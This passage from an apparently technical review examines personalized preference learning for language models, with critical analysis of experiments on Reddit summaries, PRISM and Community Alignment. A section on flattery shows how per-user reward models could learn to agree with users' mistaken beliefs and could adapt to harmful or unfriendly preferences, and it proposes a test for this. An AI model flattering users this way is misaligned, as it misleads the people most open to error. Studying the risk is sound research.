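Best-of-N can only return something the language model already writes, but training the model on a user's preferences can change its outputs much more. In the length experiment, the model wrote only empty summaries for the three workers who always preferred the shorter of two summaries, although the training data contained no empty ones.

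Li and colleagues count this as correct because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a worker who picks the shorter summary with probability 1 assigns it an infinitely higher reward, so the shortest possible summary is best. This reasoning holds for the rule they simulated, which ignores the summary's content.

A person who likes brevity could give exactly the same labels for a different reason. Suppose that all the summaries in the training data have between 20 and 50 words, and that this person's ideal length is 15. The table compares their reward with that of someone who always wants fewer words:

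| Words in the summary | Fewer is always better: $-f$ | Ideal length of 15: $-(f-15)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −225 |
| 15 | −15 | 0 |
| 20 | −20 | −25 |
| 30 | −30 | −225 |
| 50 | −50 | −1,225 |

The two rewards rank every pair in the training data the same way, but one gives an empty summary the highest possible score and the other scores it as low as a 30-word summary. The developer can't tell these two users apart by collecting more labels on the same kind of pairs, and would need comparisons that include very short summaries.

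The penalty for drifting from the starting model offers some protection if the person's choices are less consistent. Suppose someone picks a summary that is 20 words shorter 90% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 2.2, and the reward model extrapolates this gap linearly. Cutting a summary from 30 words to none then adds 3.3 to its reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value in Li and colleagues' experiment, the best policy multiplies the odds of the empty summary against the 30-word one by about 700. If those odds start at one in a million, empty summaries remain rare. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 200 trillion, and the policy would write nothing. If the labels are perfectly consistent, the ideal reward gap is infinite, so no finite penalty is enough.

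An ordinary reward model can also exaggerate a preference, but different users' opposing tastes partly cancel out in it. Conditioning on one user's vector removes this balancing effect. A developer could restore some of it by using the user vector only to choose among responses that score well with the generic vector, provided that the generic vector captures more than response length.

Li and colleagues' second experiment covers less extreme tastes. GPT-4 simulated six users, who each wanted answers that were either simple, expert, concise, detailed, friendly or unfriendly, and judged the results on 50 instructions. The personalized model beat ordinary DPO in 91% of comparisons on average, with win rates ranging from 63% for the user who wanted detail to 100% for three of the others. It also won 70% of comparisons against the starting model when that model was given the user's preference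 in words. One of the users with a 100% win rate wanted unfriendly answers. The model learned to give them because its training loss doesn't distinguish preferences that a developer would want to serve from those it wouldn't.

### Flattery and harmful preferences

Poddar and colleagues warn that a model personalized with their method could become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear, or could adapt to users with harmful aims.

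Ordinary reward models can also learn to reward sycophancy. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they learn to give higher scores to responses that mirror the user's views. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a result by Shapira and Benade that training on preferences can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the bias in the labeled comparisons.

With user vectors, that bias can differ from person to person. Suppose half of all users prefer, with probability 0.8, an answer that agrees with their mistaken belief over one that corrects it, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.5, so an ordinary reward model scores both answers equally. A personalized model scores agreement 1.39 higher for the first group. With $\beta = 0.1$, and if both answers start out equally likely, the best policy then agrees with those users about a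 million times as often as it corrects them. The users most open to flattery would therefore get the most of it, even though the reward gap averages zero across all users. The vector may also carry clues about a person's opinions, which would let the model flatter people who haven't stated a view in their prompt.

Poddar and colleagues propose several limits but don't test them. One would use the distribution of user vectors to identify rare behavior. But rare preferences aren't necessarily harmful, and such a filter could exclude the minorities that personalization is supposed to help. The filter also needs a prior that describes real users, which VPL lacks when the KL penalty has zero weight. They also suggest that a model could refuse to answer when it can't reduce its uncertainty about the user. This might stop some attacks that exploit conflicting rewards, but a user who always labels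 harmful responses as better leaves little uncertainty about what they want.

Another proposal is to let the system's designer list topics on which the model shouldn't personalize and should use a more universal set of values instead. This is the most direct limit on harmful requests, if the model recognizes the topic. It would do less to prevent flattery, which can occur on any subject where a person is wrong.

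A developer could test a personalized reward model for flattery by scoring a correct and an incorrect answer with many different user vectors. This is the equivalent of the test that *EvalSafetyGap* recommends, which varies the user's stated position on questions with known answers and measures agreement separately from correctness. Tastes in style may legitimately change the gap between the two answers' scores, but if some vectors score the incorrect answer higher, the model has learned to reward those users' mistakes.

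## Results with real annotators

With real annotators, the main test of a user vector is whether it helps predict choices held out of training. Some of those choices are slips or changes of mind, which no model can predict.

### Real labels on Reddit summaries

Li and colleagues ran this check in the first version of their paper, in February 2024. They used the Reddit summaries with the workers' real labels instead of the simulated preferences for length. They trained explicit reward models based on GPT-J 6B, and each of the ten most active workers had one soft-prompt vector. The best personalized model used $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives equal weight to the loss with the worker's own vector and the loss with the generic vector $e_0$:

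| | Ten seen workers | Unseen workers |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 60.27% | 59.20% |
| One vector per worker, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 61.72% | 60.65% |
| Gain | 1.45 points | 1.45 points |
| Comparisons in the test | 4,921 | 11,373 |
| Standard error of each accuracy | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |

Accuracy rises by the same amount for seen and unseen workers, even though unseen workers have no vectors of their own and the model scores their comparisons with $e_0$. The gain therefore can't be credited to the personal vectors. The best estimate of what a worker's own vector adds is the difference between the two groups' gains, which is zero.

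That estimate is imprecise. Both models ranked the same comparisons, so the error in each gain depends on how often their rankings differed. If they differed on a fifth of the pairs, the standard error is about 0.6 points for the gain on seen workers, 0.4 for the gain on unseen workers and 0.8 for the difference between the gains. A real personal benefit of 1.5 points could therefore have gone undetected.

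These errors also leave out differences between training runs, which can be large. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports that, during tuning of its much simpler reward models, changing only the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 3 points. If GPT-J varies half as much, chance could explain the whole gain. Alternatively, the extra soft-prompt vector or the two-part loss may have improved the shared network. Training a shared model with one soft-prompt vector for everyone would test the soft-prompt explanation.

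Setting $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the loss with the generic vector, lowered accuracy to 58.59%, below the shared model's score on either group. In the length experiment, the same change raised accuracy on seen workers by 2.5 points. The simulated workers had opposite and perfectly consistent preferences, so there was little to gain from what they had in common. Real workers agree much more and make mistakes, so training the network to fit everyone's choices may keep it from fitting each worker's errors. This could plausibly explain the reversal, but the test doesn't establish it.

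The main text of the paper's current version omits this test and instead presents simulated length preferences, on which accuracy rises from 59% to 91%. A reader could easily miss that the gain on the same workers' real labels was 1.45 points.

### How much room personalization has

The highest possible accuracy depends on how much the workers agree with each other and with themselves, so a score of about 60% may be better than it looks. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the five workers with the most labels in the Reddit dataset, TL;DR, agreed with each other. At least one worker dissented on 49% of the pairs, and at least 30% of the workers dissented on 27% of them. Each worker agreed with the majority vote between 81% and 87% of the time.

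With five voters, a minority of at least 30% means two people. If all five labelled every pair, the vote was therefore unanimous on 51% of pairs, 4–1 on 22% and 3–2 on 27%. The average worker's agreement with the majority would then be

$$0.51 \times 1 + 0.22 \times 0.8 + 0.27 \times 0.6 \approx 0.85$$

This fits the reported range. Dong and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that personalization can't add much on this dataset, but the figure is inflated because each worker's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. A fairer measure is to predict each worker's choice from the other four votes, guessing when they tie. Those predictions would be right about 77% of the time here and 50% for the coin flippers.

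The votes don't show how much of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, because two very different populations would produce almost the same votes. In the first, every worker has fixed tastes and never makes a mistake. In the second, all five workers have the same taste, but 43% of the pairs are toss-ups, and on the rest each worker picks the better summary 97% of the time.

| | Fixed, differing tastes | One shared taste, many toss-ups |
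|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 51% | 52% |
| 4–1 votes | 22% | 21% |
| 3–2 votes | 27% | 27% |
| Worker repeats a choice when asked again | 100% | 75% |
| Best possible shared model | 85% | 77% |
| Best possible personalized model | 100% | 77% |

A perfect user vector would add 15 points in the first population and nothing in the second. Asking the same workers about the same pairs again would distinguish the two populations, but Dong and colleagues list the TL;DR workers' consistency as unknown. They suggest it's probably no higher than 0.9, by comparison with good surveys, which usually have a Cronbach's alpha between 0.7 and 0.9. The comparison is loose because that statistic measures how well the questions within one survey agree, not how often a person repeats a choice.

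They also treat a person's consistency as the upper limit on a personalized model's accuracy. If consistency means the rate at which people repeat their choices, the limit is somewhat higher. Someone who picks one of two summaries with probability 0.9 makes the same choice twice with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, but a model that always predicts their usual choice is right 90% of the time.

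In both populations, the best shared model is at least 17 points above the 60% that Li and colleagues' shared model reached. Some of that gap may arise because they kept only summaries from similar models, which may be harder to tell apart than the pairs in the full dataset. Even so, a reward model could probably gain more accuracy on this data from better scoring of summaries in general than from information about the annotator.

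Dong and colleagues' own comparison of methods is consistent with this. They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B in several ways, including one shared model, a separate model for each worker, a P-RLHF-style model with learned user vectors, and VPL. On TL;DR, all of these performed about equally well. The only method that did clearly worse put three of the worker's past comparisons into a language model's prompt, and it performed close to chance.

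The result for separate models is informative because these five workers supplied the most labels in the dataset. If they had strong and very different tastes, a model trained on one worker's labels should have beaten the shared model. It didn't, but each separate model had far less data for learning what makes a good summary, which could have hidden a modest benefit.

Dong and colleagues found a similar contrast when they fine-tuned a reward model, already trained for safety and reasoning, for individual users. Its safety and reasoning scores barely changed with the real TL;DR labels but fell by up to 20% with labels from simulated users. Because this test used separate models, it doesn't show how much a user vector would affect safety. It does suggest that training on the real workers' labels preserved more of what the model had already learned.

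### Win rates on PRISM

The TL;DR workers all did the same narrow task, while PRISM covers much more varied conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. At each turn, a participant read responses from several language models, rated them, and chose one to continue the conversation. The participants also described themselves and what they wanted from an AI system.

Li and colleagues trained language models on these choices with their personalized version of DPO. Both the personalized models and an ordinary DPO model received the participants' written descriptions, and the personalized models also received user vectors. GPT-4o then played the participant and picked the better of two responses:

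| Personalized model | Wins against ordinary DPO | Wins against the participant's chosen response | Users won against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual vectors | 64.5% | 60.5% | 12 of 20 |
| Ten shared blocks | 61.8% | 61.8% | 12 of 20 |
| 100 shared blocks | 65.8% | 60.5% | 13 of 20 |

These win rates reflect how well the language model writes, not how well a reward model predicts which of two existing responses a participant preferred. The personalized model could write better responses without ranking other models' responses any better. The judge's verdicts are also estimates of what the participant would have liked, because the judge based them on the participant's profile, feedback and other choices.

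With only 76 samples, a win rate of 65% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. The samples came from 20 people, and samples from the same person may resemble each other, which would make the true margin wider. At the level of users, a fair coin would give 12 or more heads in 20 tosses a quarter of the time.

Li and colleagues also count a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. If $t$ is the share of ties, each would score

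$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = 50\% + \frac{t}{2}$$

With ties in 20% of the samples, both models would win 60% of the time, close to the reported figures.

Ten of the 20 participants were absent from the training data. For these ten, the personalized models used the generic vector and the written description, so any improvement came from something other than a personal vector, as on TL;DR. The win rates combine both groups.

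A larger test gives somewhat stronger evidence. Li and colleagues trained a version with ten shared blocks and no written descriptions, and compared it with ordinary DPO on 256 conversation turns from 70 participants. The model won 65.4% of the comparisons and did better than DPO for 51 of the 70 participants. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this result, though ties still raise the score. The same model won only 51.3% of the comparisons in the smaller test, which shows how much the results depend on who is in the sample.

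### Giving a user someone else's vector

A direct way to test the effect of user vectors is to score one person's choices with another person's vector, using the same model. If the vectors contain information about individual tastes, accuracy should fall. Comparing a personalized model with a shared one doesn't isolate the vector's effect, because the two models can differ in other ways.

*Reward Basis Decomposition* reports this test on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset with about 15,000 participants from five countries. Its method, RBD, uses frozen hidden states from an 8-billion-parameter reward model and gives each user weights on shared reward directions. Each user's weights are a population term plus a personal term, like a generic vector plus an offset. The training loss separately penalizes the size of the personal terms.

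On simulated users, a user's own weights predicted their choices 40 points more accurately than another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

Setting every personal term to zero after training on Community Alignment changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on average. The model beat the reward model it started from by 3 points, but all of that gain came from the population term. In another check, the researchers split 941 participants into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with 66.97% accuracy, almost the same as the 67.17% for that half's own direction.

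Neither the penalty on the personal terms nor a shortage of labels explains the lack of a personal benefit. Removing the penalty, which could have made those terms too small to matter, didn't help. On Community Alignment, participants supplied a median of 225 comparisons each, and there was no benefit even for the 37 people with at least 250.

A shortage of labels is a more serious concern on PRISM. With about 15 labels, the standard error of even a single weight is at least $2/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.5$. A person with a weight of 0.5 picks the option with more of that feature 62% of the time, so 15 labels aren't enough to reliably distinguish them from someone who doesn't care about it. With 225 labels the error falls to about 0.13, which makes the result on Community Alignment stronger evidence.

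To test whether the method could detect a taste from so few labels, the researchers added an artificial one to the PRISM data. They removed the existing preference along one direction of the embeddings, then gave two groups of users opposite preferences along it. With 15 comparisons per user, the personal weights predicted 88% of choices correctly, against 57% for a single direction shared by all users. But the added signal was half as long as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings, and they report no weaker signal except zero. The test shows that 15 labels are enough to detect a strong taste that divides people into two camps, but not whether they are enough for a mild one.

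Personal weights didn't help with new users either. The researchers trained on 140 Community Alignment participants, then froze everything except the personal terms and fitted those for 60 others:

| Labels from the new user | Population term only | With a fitted personal term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 points |
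| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 points |

The changes are about as large as the variation between runs, and none is positive. Personalizing the rewards after five labels would probably have given slightly worse results than using the population term for everyone.

These results apply to weights on frozen hidden states. This method can't detect a taste that the hidden states don't record or that depends on them nonlinearly. P-RLHF's soft prompt changes how the language model processes the text for each user, and VPL has a nonlinear reward network, so either could in principle capture tastes that RBD misses. Running the same swap on those two models would take little compute because it needs no retraining. Some evidence on VPL is discouraging, since in Lee and colleagues' comparison it predicted new annotators' choices less accurately than a model with no user input.

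*Reward Basis Decomposition* also found a mistake in the public code for LoRe, which fits each user's weights by gradient descent. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected one as a Python list, so rejected responses reached the language model with extra brackets and quotation marks, and a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. Fixing this lowered LoRe's accuracy on held-out pairs from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the mistake had affected their published accuracies. Other results that rely on the same preprocessing would also need checking.

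### Tests built from users' stated needs

Real choices are noisy, and it's hard to know how much of the noise a better model could remove. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of responses in which one clearly suits the user better. It takes 2,830 questions from a question-answering dataset, each asked by a different real user, with a list of the points that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered these points and one that avoided them. The first is labeled as preferred, so the labels are based on what users needed from an answer, not on their choices between responses.

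Human raters confirmed that the preferred responses fit the users' needs much better, scoring them 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 on the personal points, compared with about 1.5 for the rejected responses. The preferred responses also scored higher for helpfulness, at 4.9 to 5.0 against 4.3 to 4.6, so the ratings don't quite support Ma and colleagues' claim that the two responses differ only in how well they fit the user. A model can therefore do well without any information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash reached 72% to 76% accuracy this way, depending on the subject, and a simple classifier that counted only common function words such as "the" and "of" reached 61% to 65%. With the list of personal points, Gemini 3 Flash reached 98% to 99%, so nearly all the pairs have a clear answer when the user's needs are given.

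VPL's encoder normally takes several labelled comparisons from the same user as input, but the benchmark has only one question per user, which leaves none for the encoder. Ma and colleagues kept VPL's encoder and reward network but put a written profile of the user into the prompt. A frozen language model then turned the prompt and response into vectors. They trained this version on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, using profiles that another language model wrote from each visitor's past questions.

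The table averages their results over the benchmark's three subject areas:

| Language model | Method | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3B | VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% |
| Llama 8B | Bradley–Terry | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| Llama 8B | VPL | 64.2% | 66.6% |

Without the profile, VPL is 15 points less accurate than the Bradley–Terry model when both use the smaller language model, and 5 points more accurate when both use the larger one. Personalization is unlikely to explain either gap, because the profile changes VPL's accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. The Bradley–Terry model also loses 11 points when the language model gets larger, which suggests training went wrong in some of these runs. InternLM2-7B, an existing reward model, averaged 70.9% with no profile and no training for this task, higher than VPL's best average of 66.6%.

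The label "without profile" may not mean the same thing for both methods. Ma and colleagues mention some user context in describing the Bradley–Terry model, even for the version without the generated profile. If that version does receive user context, it isn't a purely shared baseline, and its lead with the smaller language model is even weaker evidence about what VPL gains from knowing the user.

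The benchmark shows that existing reward models miss much of what individuals need. But it has only one question per person, so it can't test whether a vector learned from someone's earlier choices would help.
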